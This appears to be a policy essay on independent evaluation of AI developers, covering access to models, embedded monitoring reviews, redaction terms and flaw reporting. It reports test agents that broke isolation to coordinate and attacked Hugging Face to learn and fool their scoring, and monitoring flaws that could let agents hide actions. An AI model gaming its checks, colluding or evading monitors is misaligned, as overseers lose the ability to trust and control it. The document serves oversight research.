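Another gap is that evaluators usually write their own prompts, and only the developer knows how closely these resemble real use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reports the results of a pilot that let outsiders study actual conversations. It describes projects by a Stanford laboratory that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford laboratory that studied how people feel while using it, and METR. Each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May without seeing any of them.

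The researchers used a tool called Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The tool then groups the answers and shows the researcher only the categories and their percentages. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

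This kind of access could support much stronger claims about ordinary use than a test can. If Claude found no cases of a certain failure in 250,000 randomly chosen conversations, the upper bound on the failure's rate would be about 0.001%. But that assumes Claude recognises every case. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles, and if it can't recognise them at all, the result puts no limit on the rate.

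The researchers had little chance to check the tool's results, because they couldn't read the conversations. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over several weeks, but for outsiders each attempt would have needed another privacy review. The researchers therefore practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI. It contains more casual and creative chat than Claude usually gets, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on the real data. METR did have one useful check, which was to compare Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study of programmers. The two were correlated. Anthropic could offer a more general check by adding invented conversations with known answers to the real ones and reporting how many the tool classified correctly.

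Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got round its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why. The loss is small for a study of work habits but would be large for a study of jailbreaks. The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, so it is unclear how many researchers Anthropic could accommodate.

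### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, recommends in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that evaluators get only the minimum information necessary, with protection for training data and weights. An evaluator checking the developer's own results may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. For evaluators who bring their own tests, the Forum suggests that a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough. It adds that full replication is expensive, that some methods would reveal trade secrets, and that few organisations have the skills and security for the most sensitive work.

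Matching access to the job is sensible, but the Forum's minimum is too low for some jobs. Testing a representative version with its safeguards on can show that a danger exists, but not that the underlying model lacks a dangerous ability. For that purpose, the Forum says only that a version with limited safety training may "potentially be helpful". OpenAI is stricter in its playbook, where it writes that a score does not measure an ability if the test set-up prevents the model from showing it. The playbook is mainly about tools and budgets, but the same reasoning applies to a model that refuses the task, or to a query limit that ends the test early. The playbook deliberately does not cover how outsiders should test a model for harmful tendencies, where the case for white-box access is strongest.

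Apollo instead proposes giving outside evaluators access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that something else would work as well. Under the Forum's approach, the evaluator in effect has to justify each request. Apollo's rule seems better when a developer wants outsiders to confirm that a danger is absent. If the developer's own staff had to examine activations to reach that conclusion, outsiders can hardly confirm it from the model's answers alone. But an evaluator with the same access as an employee and weaker computer security than the developer would be an attractive target for thieves.

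### Giving access without giving away the model

Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which security risks. They wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and elsewhere. They rate each combination of access and threat as high, medium or low. The ratings are expert judgements that the researchers call indicative.

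Even black-box access, which allows only ordinary queries, carries a high risk of jailbreaks and a medium risk of theft, since someone can train a rival model on the answers. Permission to read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental leaks. Permission to change them is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor that affects every later user. A developer can therefore make white-box access, meaning access to the internals, considerably safer by letting evaluators read them but not change the version that customers use.

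Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and soon the whole model, weights included, was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good reason not to send evaluators the weights, but evaluators can do much white-box work without receiving them. Under what researchers call structured access, the evaluator sends an instruction, such as a request to record certain activations while the model answers a question, and the developer's computers carry it out and return the result.

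Hurel and colleagues also recommend familiar security measures, including hardware security keys, session logs, systems that block file exports, and credentials that expire automatically. Expiry is easy to overlook, but without it an intruder could use a forgotten evaluator account long after the test has ended. More ambitious tools are less ready, such as secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that keep each side's secrets from the other. They still need everyone online at the same time. Where remote tools aren't good enough, the evaluator can work in a supervised room at the developer's office.

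RUSI's framework, by Hurel and colleagues, borrows the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but moves raw reasoning and the model's standing instructions from Level 1 to Level 2. A developer and an evaluator could therefore agree on "Level 1 access" and expect quite different things, so their contract should list exactly what the evaluator gets.

### Matching claims to access

A developer may still have good reasons to refuse some of the access an evaluator wants. The evaluator can then usually publish a narrower claim that the available access supports. The table gives the least access that could support some common claims, assuming the evaluator has enough time and skill to use it. The last column lists doubts that would remain even after a careful test.

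| Claim | Least access that could support it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The released model can produce a certain harmful answer | An ordinary account | How often it happens |
| The model fails in less than 1% of ordinary requests of a certain kind | At least 300 independent, representative queries with no failures | Whether the model suspected a test |
| It fails in less than 0.01% of them | At least 30,000 such queries, or word probabilities if the answers are short | The same, and whether the sample reflects real use |
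| The safeguards withstand skilled attackers | The released version, details of its safeguards, and generous time and query limits | Attacks that nobody tried |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without refusals or filters, raw reasoning, and strong tools and budgets; also fine-tuning if attackers could do it | Better methods of drawing the ability out |
| The model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test | Raw reasoning that the evaluator can edit, plus activations to detect unspoken suspicion | Whether researchers have read the internal signals correctly |
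| The model has no hidden backdoor | White-box access and detailed information about its training | Backdoors that current methods cannot find |
| The developer reported its own test results accurately | The same version of the model, with full test methods, transcripts and results | Tests that the developer never disclosed |
| People rarely use the model for a certain purpose | Grouped data on real conversations, with a measured error rate | Uses that the classifying model doesn't recognise |
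| The developer would catch its own models misbehaving | Employee-like access to its monitoring systems, incident records and staff | Misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the records |

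## What has evaluators' work inside the companies shown?

Developers increasingly use their strongest models inside the company to write code, run experiments, and train and check other models. AI agents doing this work often have fewer restrictions than the public versions, and may be able to reach model weights or training systems. An evaluator with only API access can test how a model behaves when given a task, but can't see what the developer's own agents have access to, which of their actions the monitoring software covers, or whether anyone reads the alerts.

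If a developer built a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely, evaluators would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, as Charnock and colleagues point out in their September paper on embedded assessments. The copy would also soon be out of date, because developers constantly change the originals. A developer's own figures can be misleading too. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July.

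Working on site can also be more secure. A remote evaluator needs login details that someone could steal. METR disclosed in August that attackers had taken one of its API keys earlier in the year. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. A similar theft from an evaluator with access to a model's internals could be far more serious.

### Testing the monitors

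METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. METR called another "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a test through an API would very probably have missed it. The exercise was narrow, and METR's public account doesn't mention any test of what happens after an alert, such as whether it reaches a person in time to prevent harm.

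METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October.

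OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified this when they published. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, so the findings describe the system as it stood on 21 July.

At each company, one or two people found new flaws within three weeks. Other flaws probably remain, though exercises this small can't show how many. METR took part in both exercises, and it would be useful to know whether a different organisation would find the same kinds of problem.

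### The Hugging Face investigation

The Hugging Face incident began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. When OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test in early July, many therefore had a task they could not complete as intended and started looking for ways to cheat.

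OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face in search of clues about how the test was scored.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

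Testing before release would not have covered most of these agents. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack, but METR estimates that only about 5% of the agents ran on that model. The rest ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype, which the company never intended to release.

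On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and one from Redwood investigate how the agents behaved. The agreement listed seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later.

The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice in August, which made six days in total, and the later visits substantially changed their findings. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a larger set, chosen by whether an agent had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators learned only then that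 a word they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent that had been handing out work to hundreds of others.

Three people would each have had to read about 70 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators also had 1.2 million message board entries, mostly fragments of files. They therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. METR took no payment.

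The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies, but said it could not rule out that the model had presented a misleading picture. METR also found that the model often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically.

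The investigation still produced an explanation that outsiders would have struggled to reach. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas The Decoder had described their goal as stealing test solutions. METR's explanation is more worrying because it suggests that the agents were trying to defeat the checks on their work. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had assembled the data. The investigators estimate that the data they eventually had covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the attack.

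They could not run experiments on the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The outsiders thus had the same access to the model as employees, but they could not find out whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement excluded that question, along with how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

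The question of a wider pattern has since become more important. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their agreement did not cover checking it.

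### What the chief executives promised, and what Anthropic did

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and much the same permissions as its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

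"Employee-like" is a loose standard, since a company's employees don't all have the same access. Charnock and colleagues suggest comparing evaluators' access with that of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. The developer would have to justify refusing a request, as under Apollo's proposal for testing models. This test is practical because a developer can't easily call a request excessive when its own staff need the same access for the same job.

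Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes close to that standard. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

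METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic has created for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require certain redactions. Those in the top tier get all this and access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

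According to Infobae, Anthropic says that evaluators of leading models need expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio's current terms don't meet the last condition. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

It is too early to judge the METR arrangement by its results. METR published reviews of two sections of the August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without working inside the company.

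The team may prove too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his argument, since a single incident produced more material than three people could read. But a permanent team can at least choose its priorities over months, and it can find something the company has missed without covering everything.

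### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The newsletter thezvi quotes their terms at length:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
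| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

Some of this access is unusually deep. Apollo and METR will be able to study versions of models saved during training, which may show bad behaviour that can no longer be seen in later versions. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models whose weights are private. As recently as January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator with full access of that kind.

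The assessors have much less freedom inside OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx thinks open conversations matter because staff can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

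METR's scope is also narrower than it wanted. It had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was "less expansive". The newsletter thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI could give the assessors different amounts of time and access.

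OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. It told public radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord.

The critics are right about the pledge, because someone who needs permission for most conversations and has no access to the company's messages does not have ordinary employee access. But a limited start doesn't prove that OpenAI has abandoned the promise. Anthropic also started small, going from one visitor in March to six people with desks in October. OpenAI has less excuse for doing so, because it had already hosted two embedded assessments over the summer. The broader monitoring review with METR and the second visit by Transluce should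 give an early indication of whether access is growing.

### What should an embedded team look at?

Charnock and colleagues recommend that every embedded assessment cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the controls that limit what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. But findings about monitoring go out of date quickly, and testing the controls requires seeing some of the company's most sensitive security arrangements. Evaluators also need about as much expertise as the developer's senior researchers to judge whether today's training methods will keep stronger models well behaved, and few organisations can spare such people.

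Evidence can come from systems, staff and documents, and evaluators need to compare all three. Testing live systems shows how safeguards work in practice, but can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Staff know things that nobody has written down, although they may censor themselves around visitors or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Documents let evaluators check the company's claims, but its lawyers may worry that a court will order an evaluator to hand over those documents. A US federal court once made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a security breach.

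Giving evaluators access to a company's Slack is difficult because safety discussions there are mixed with personal information and business plans. That is a fair reason to withhold some messages but a weaker one for withholding them all, since the company could open only the channels where staff discuss safety tests and incidents.

### How long should evaluators stay?

A fixed visit lets both sides know the cost in advance, but they have to set its length before the evaluators understand what they are looking at. OpenAI's two days for the Hugging Face investigation turned out to be far too short. A flexible visit ends when the evaluators have answered the agreed questions. They can follow up surprises, but staffing is harder to plan, and the two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient.

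Charnock and colleagues prefer the kind of continuous presence Amodei promised, because AI companies change their systems often. Other industries already have this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently inside national banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Anthropic compared its METR arrangement with bank supervision.

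The comparison is useful but incomplete. Six people is more than the minimum at a nuclear plant, but a plant changes much more slowly than an AI company. Resident inspectors work for the government, so a plant or bank can't make them leave, whereas Anthropic hosts METR voluntarily. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for years may come to see things as the staff do. Rotating them would help, though each newcomer would have to learn the systems from scratch. Colleagues who work outside the company could also review the findings.

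If evaluators can't stay permanently, someone has to decide when they visit. Leaving this to the developer makes trials easy to arrange, but the developer may invite evaluators mainly when it expects good results. Regular visits avoid that problem but give the company time to tidy up beforehand. Visits can also follow a trigger, such as a serious incident or a large jump in a model's abilities, which saves scarce staff for when they are most needed. But the developer has to notice the trigger and report it. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, so a rule requiring it to call in evaluators after an incident could not have brought them in before then.

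Unannounced visits give the most accurate picture of ordinary practice, and inspectors use them in nuclear safeguards and food hygiene. They are awkward for an AI company that has to vet visitors, prepare laptops and perhaps pause a training run. Evaluators who already worked in the building would avoid most of these problems, and they could ask without warning for the records of a randomly chosen day.

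### When the company doesn't act

METR's public account of its March exercise describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic declined to fix a problem. None was needed for the flaw that Anthropic fixed within a day, but the company might be more reluctant to make a repair that was expensive or delayed a new model.

Charnock and colleagues would first make one senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, answerable for the company's response to evaluators' findings. This is simple to arrange, but that person may want to play down bad news or may lack the authority to impose a costly fix. Serious or unresolved problems would therefore go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company and the evaluators would have to agree in advance which problems were serious enough to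 send there. Evaluators would also have to stay or return to check the fixes.

Charnock and colleagues want a further route to a government body with the power to investigate or require changes in the most serious cases. They accept that this will be hard to set up while assessments are voluntary, because it may make developers less willing to invite evaluators. They also want individual evaluators to be able to report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer.

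## Who controls what researchers report and publish?

If a company ignores evaluators' warnings, the evaluators can pressure it by publishing them, provided their contract allows it. A company has good reasons to keep some things unpublished, such as a working attack or a customer's data, but a clause broad enough to protect these will usually cover embarrassing results too. Uninvited researchers have no such contract and nobody edits their reports, but they have to decide whom to warn before publishing and how long to wait.

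### From silence to a detailed report

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure. Evaluators might publish nothing, or only a statement giving the company, purpose and dates of the review. They might summarise their findings, their access and its limits. A detailed report would add the evidence and reasoning, so readers could judge how well these support each conclusion.

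A bare statement can mislead, because readers may assume that a company willing to host a review has passed it. A summary is more useful, but readers can't check it. CNA reports that one flaw METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions, but outsiders have seen only a broad summary. The two sides may also disagree about what to include. Charnock and colleagues expect pressure to leave out near misses because they caused no harm, even when they reveal a serious weakness.

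They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter and a published response from the company saying which recommendations it will adopt and why it rejects the others. They also discuss an exit clause that would let the company suppress the findings, as long as the evaluators could still disclose the purpose and dates of their visit. This clause might reassure a nervous company, but companies with the worst results would be the most tempted to use it.

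METR made withdrawing even easier in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. A company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. These four stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another company joined and then withdrew.

### What a company may redact

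A redaction right lets a company remove certain information from a report before publication, while a right of approval lets it block the whole report. If the redaction right covers any non-public information, the company can remove almost as much, because most of what evaluators learn inside a company is non-public.

The categories of information that a company may remove therefore matter. Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal by Dario Amodei under which a company could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. The "commercially sensitive" category is the weak point, because a company preparing to sell shares could apply it to almost any bad news. Anthropic's October agreement with METR seems to restrict the company more. According to UA.News, Anthropic gave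 up the right to block METR's publications and may request removals only in narrow categories, which include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

METR uses four criteria to judge whether a company's redactions are fair: what kind of material the company removed, whether its stated reasons are accurate, whether its interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing, and whether any removal bears on METR's disagreements with the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies these criteria to Anthropic's own assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version and explained each removal in a footnote. It cited intellectual property for four of them, which METR thought was mostly right, although one passage contained commercially sensitive information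 rather than intellectual property. Anthropic cited public safety for the fifth, and METR would have cited operational security as well. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though it believed Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

Readers of the review also could not see Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions from METR. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR objected that Anthropic had not analysed why. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic privately shared information about the cause that the review does not disclose. METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have made such answers public.

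### How to say that a redaction matters

An evaluator can explain how much a removal matters without revealing the removed material. Suppose a company removes a test result about its monitoring from the evaluator's report. The evaluator could write that one of its three conclusions depends mainly on a result the company removed for security reasons, and that it would have much less confidence in that conclusion without the result. It could add that readers can check the other two conclusions from public evidence.

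METR's Lucas Sato similarly listed on the forum LessWrong what had been removed from METR's report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of it had affected METR's conclusions.

Evaluators can disclose redactions only if their contract allows it. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions in their report on OpenAI's monitoring, though CNA reports that they expect more openness in future. Under its October agreement with Anthropic, METR can describe the nature of a removal and publicly dispute the reason for it.

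Some evaluators mention only the redactions they consider important. In the four-company study, METR noted a redaction only if it was highly relevant to the conclusions, and acknowledged that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. Marking every redaction where it occurs and giving the reason, as Anthropic did in its sabotage report, would be fairer to readers.

### The terms companies have set

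OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish work done under the contract. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit the review to those grounds. They also define confidential information broadly enough to include the terms of the contract and anything testers discover by using a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date.

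This creates a large gap, because a company may never release some of its most important models, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but two years is a very long time in AI. The newsletter thezvi notes a similar limit in OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Transluce, under which Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

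OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. An informal understanding like this is most likely to fail when the findings are serious.

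Evaluators also soften reports themselves. Reuters writes that METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement. METR made a similar admission about its four-company study, which left out some unflattering claims that METR could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. Narrowing developers' right to redact would not have prevented the softening in either case.

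In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the companies were considering having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position in talks with some evaluators.

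Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

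Neither reply really contradicts the Reuters account. Anthropic's reply applies to "current" conversations, and the company keeps approval rights over newcomers, who would include the lowest of its three tiers of evaluators. OpenAI's reply doesn't specify how much the company would treat as confidential. Still, both companies later announced better terms with their most prominent evaluators than those Reuters described.

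Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

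Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two days during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it doesn't need OpenAI's attestation. If the logs are missing, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. This requirement protects OpenAI from a report based on gossip or a misunderstanding, and if OpenAI refuses, its refusal becomes public. But staff are most useful for telling Apollo what nobody wrote down, which is also what Apollo will find hardest to confirm independently. A request for attestation may also reveal who talked, a serious worry for employees who saw OpenAI dismiss three colleagues in October.

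| Work | What the company can do to the report | What the evaluators can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve or block it | That OpenAI approved it, and what OpenAI could have blocked |
| METR's four-company study | Redact non-public information about itself, or withdraw silently | Which redactions METR considers highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood's exercise on OpenAI's monitoring | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
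| METR's work inside Anthropic | Request removals in narrow categories | The nature of each removal, and whether METR thinks it justified |
| Apollo's work inside OpenAI | Request removal of confidential information, or decline to confirm what staff said | How a removal or refusal limits the conclusions |

### When a trade secret is also evidence of risk

The hardest disputes concern facts that a competitor could use but that the public also needs to judge a danger. METR faced this problem in a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

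METR published the study on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty.

For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted about 100 pages and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removals included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration of AI R&D.

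Wording alone can't solve the problem. Suppose the full report showed that a new way of using AI agents had halved the computing needed to train a model. Competitors would want to know the method, and the public would want to know whether such savings were likely to continue. METR could report the size of the saving and leave out the method. But if rivals had thought the approach hopeless, they would learn from the figure alone that it was worth trying.

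ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the defence given by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The second reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits. It is also convenient for Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company was planning to go public later that month. Outsiders can't tell how many of the removed passages would have helped a competitor.

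METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. Its report included a table of the key evidence METR could and could not discuss. A German reprint of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's warning that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence, so a second group of readers would have been especially useful.

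A government body could provide that second reading. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could send such a body a largely unredacted report in particularly serious cases, and thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for this one. Publishing the evidence after a delay would also protect the company, but if the delay were long enough for the secrets to lose their value, the warning would probably come too late to be useful.

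McCandlish described the study as separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, so METR was working at the company under two sets of publication terms that autumn. If Anthropic applied the narrower categories to the next similar study, readers might see much more of the evidence.

METR had also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. According to METR's summary, as reproduced by uncutnews.ch, an October article listed high-level questions about the acceleration of AI research that the public would need to understand to judge that risk. METR used these questions to organise its conclusions about Anthropic. If companies and evaluators agreed on such a list before the work began, readers could at least see which questions the redactions had left unanswered.

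### How should uninvited researchers report a flaw?

A developer can't redact an uninvited researcher's report, but its safe harbour may require the researcher to delay publication. In return, the researcher needs someone at the company to read the report and act on it.

Software security handles this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it and publishes after they have had time to do so. At a workshop in October 2024, several security specialists urged AI developers to adopt it. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University cautioned that AI flaws are more complicated, according to Freedom to Tinker, a blog from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. She said this was because the flaws can be anywhere in a system, including the software around the model, and AI developers don't share the security field's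 habits.

HackerOne's Ilona Cohen told the workshop that she uses "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from the outside world, and "AI safety" to mean protecting the outside world from AI. Under that distinction, a company that accepts only security reports may have nobody responsible for reading a report that its AI gives racist answers.

Several of the workshop's speakers co-wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which makes three proposals. The first is a standard flaw report, in which the researcher identifies the system and version, describes what happened and when, explains how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates and the people it could affect. A developer can then sort reports quickly and send them to the right team.

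Reports of AI flaws need more evidence than reports of most software bugs, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A report that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose is hard to act on by itself. If it also includes the model version, the prompts and settings, and how often the failure occurred, such as in 14 of 200 attempts, the developer can repeat the test and later check whether its fix worked.

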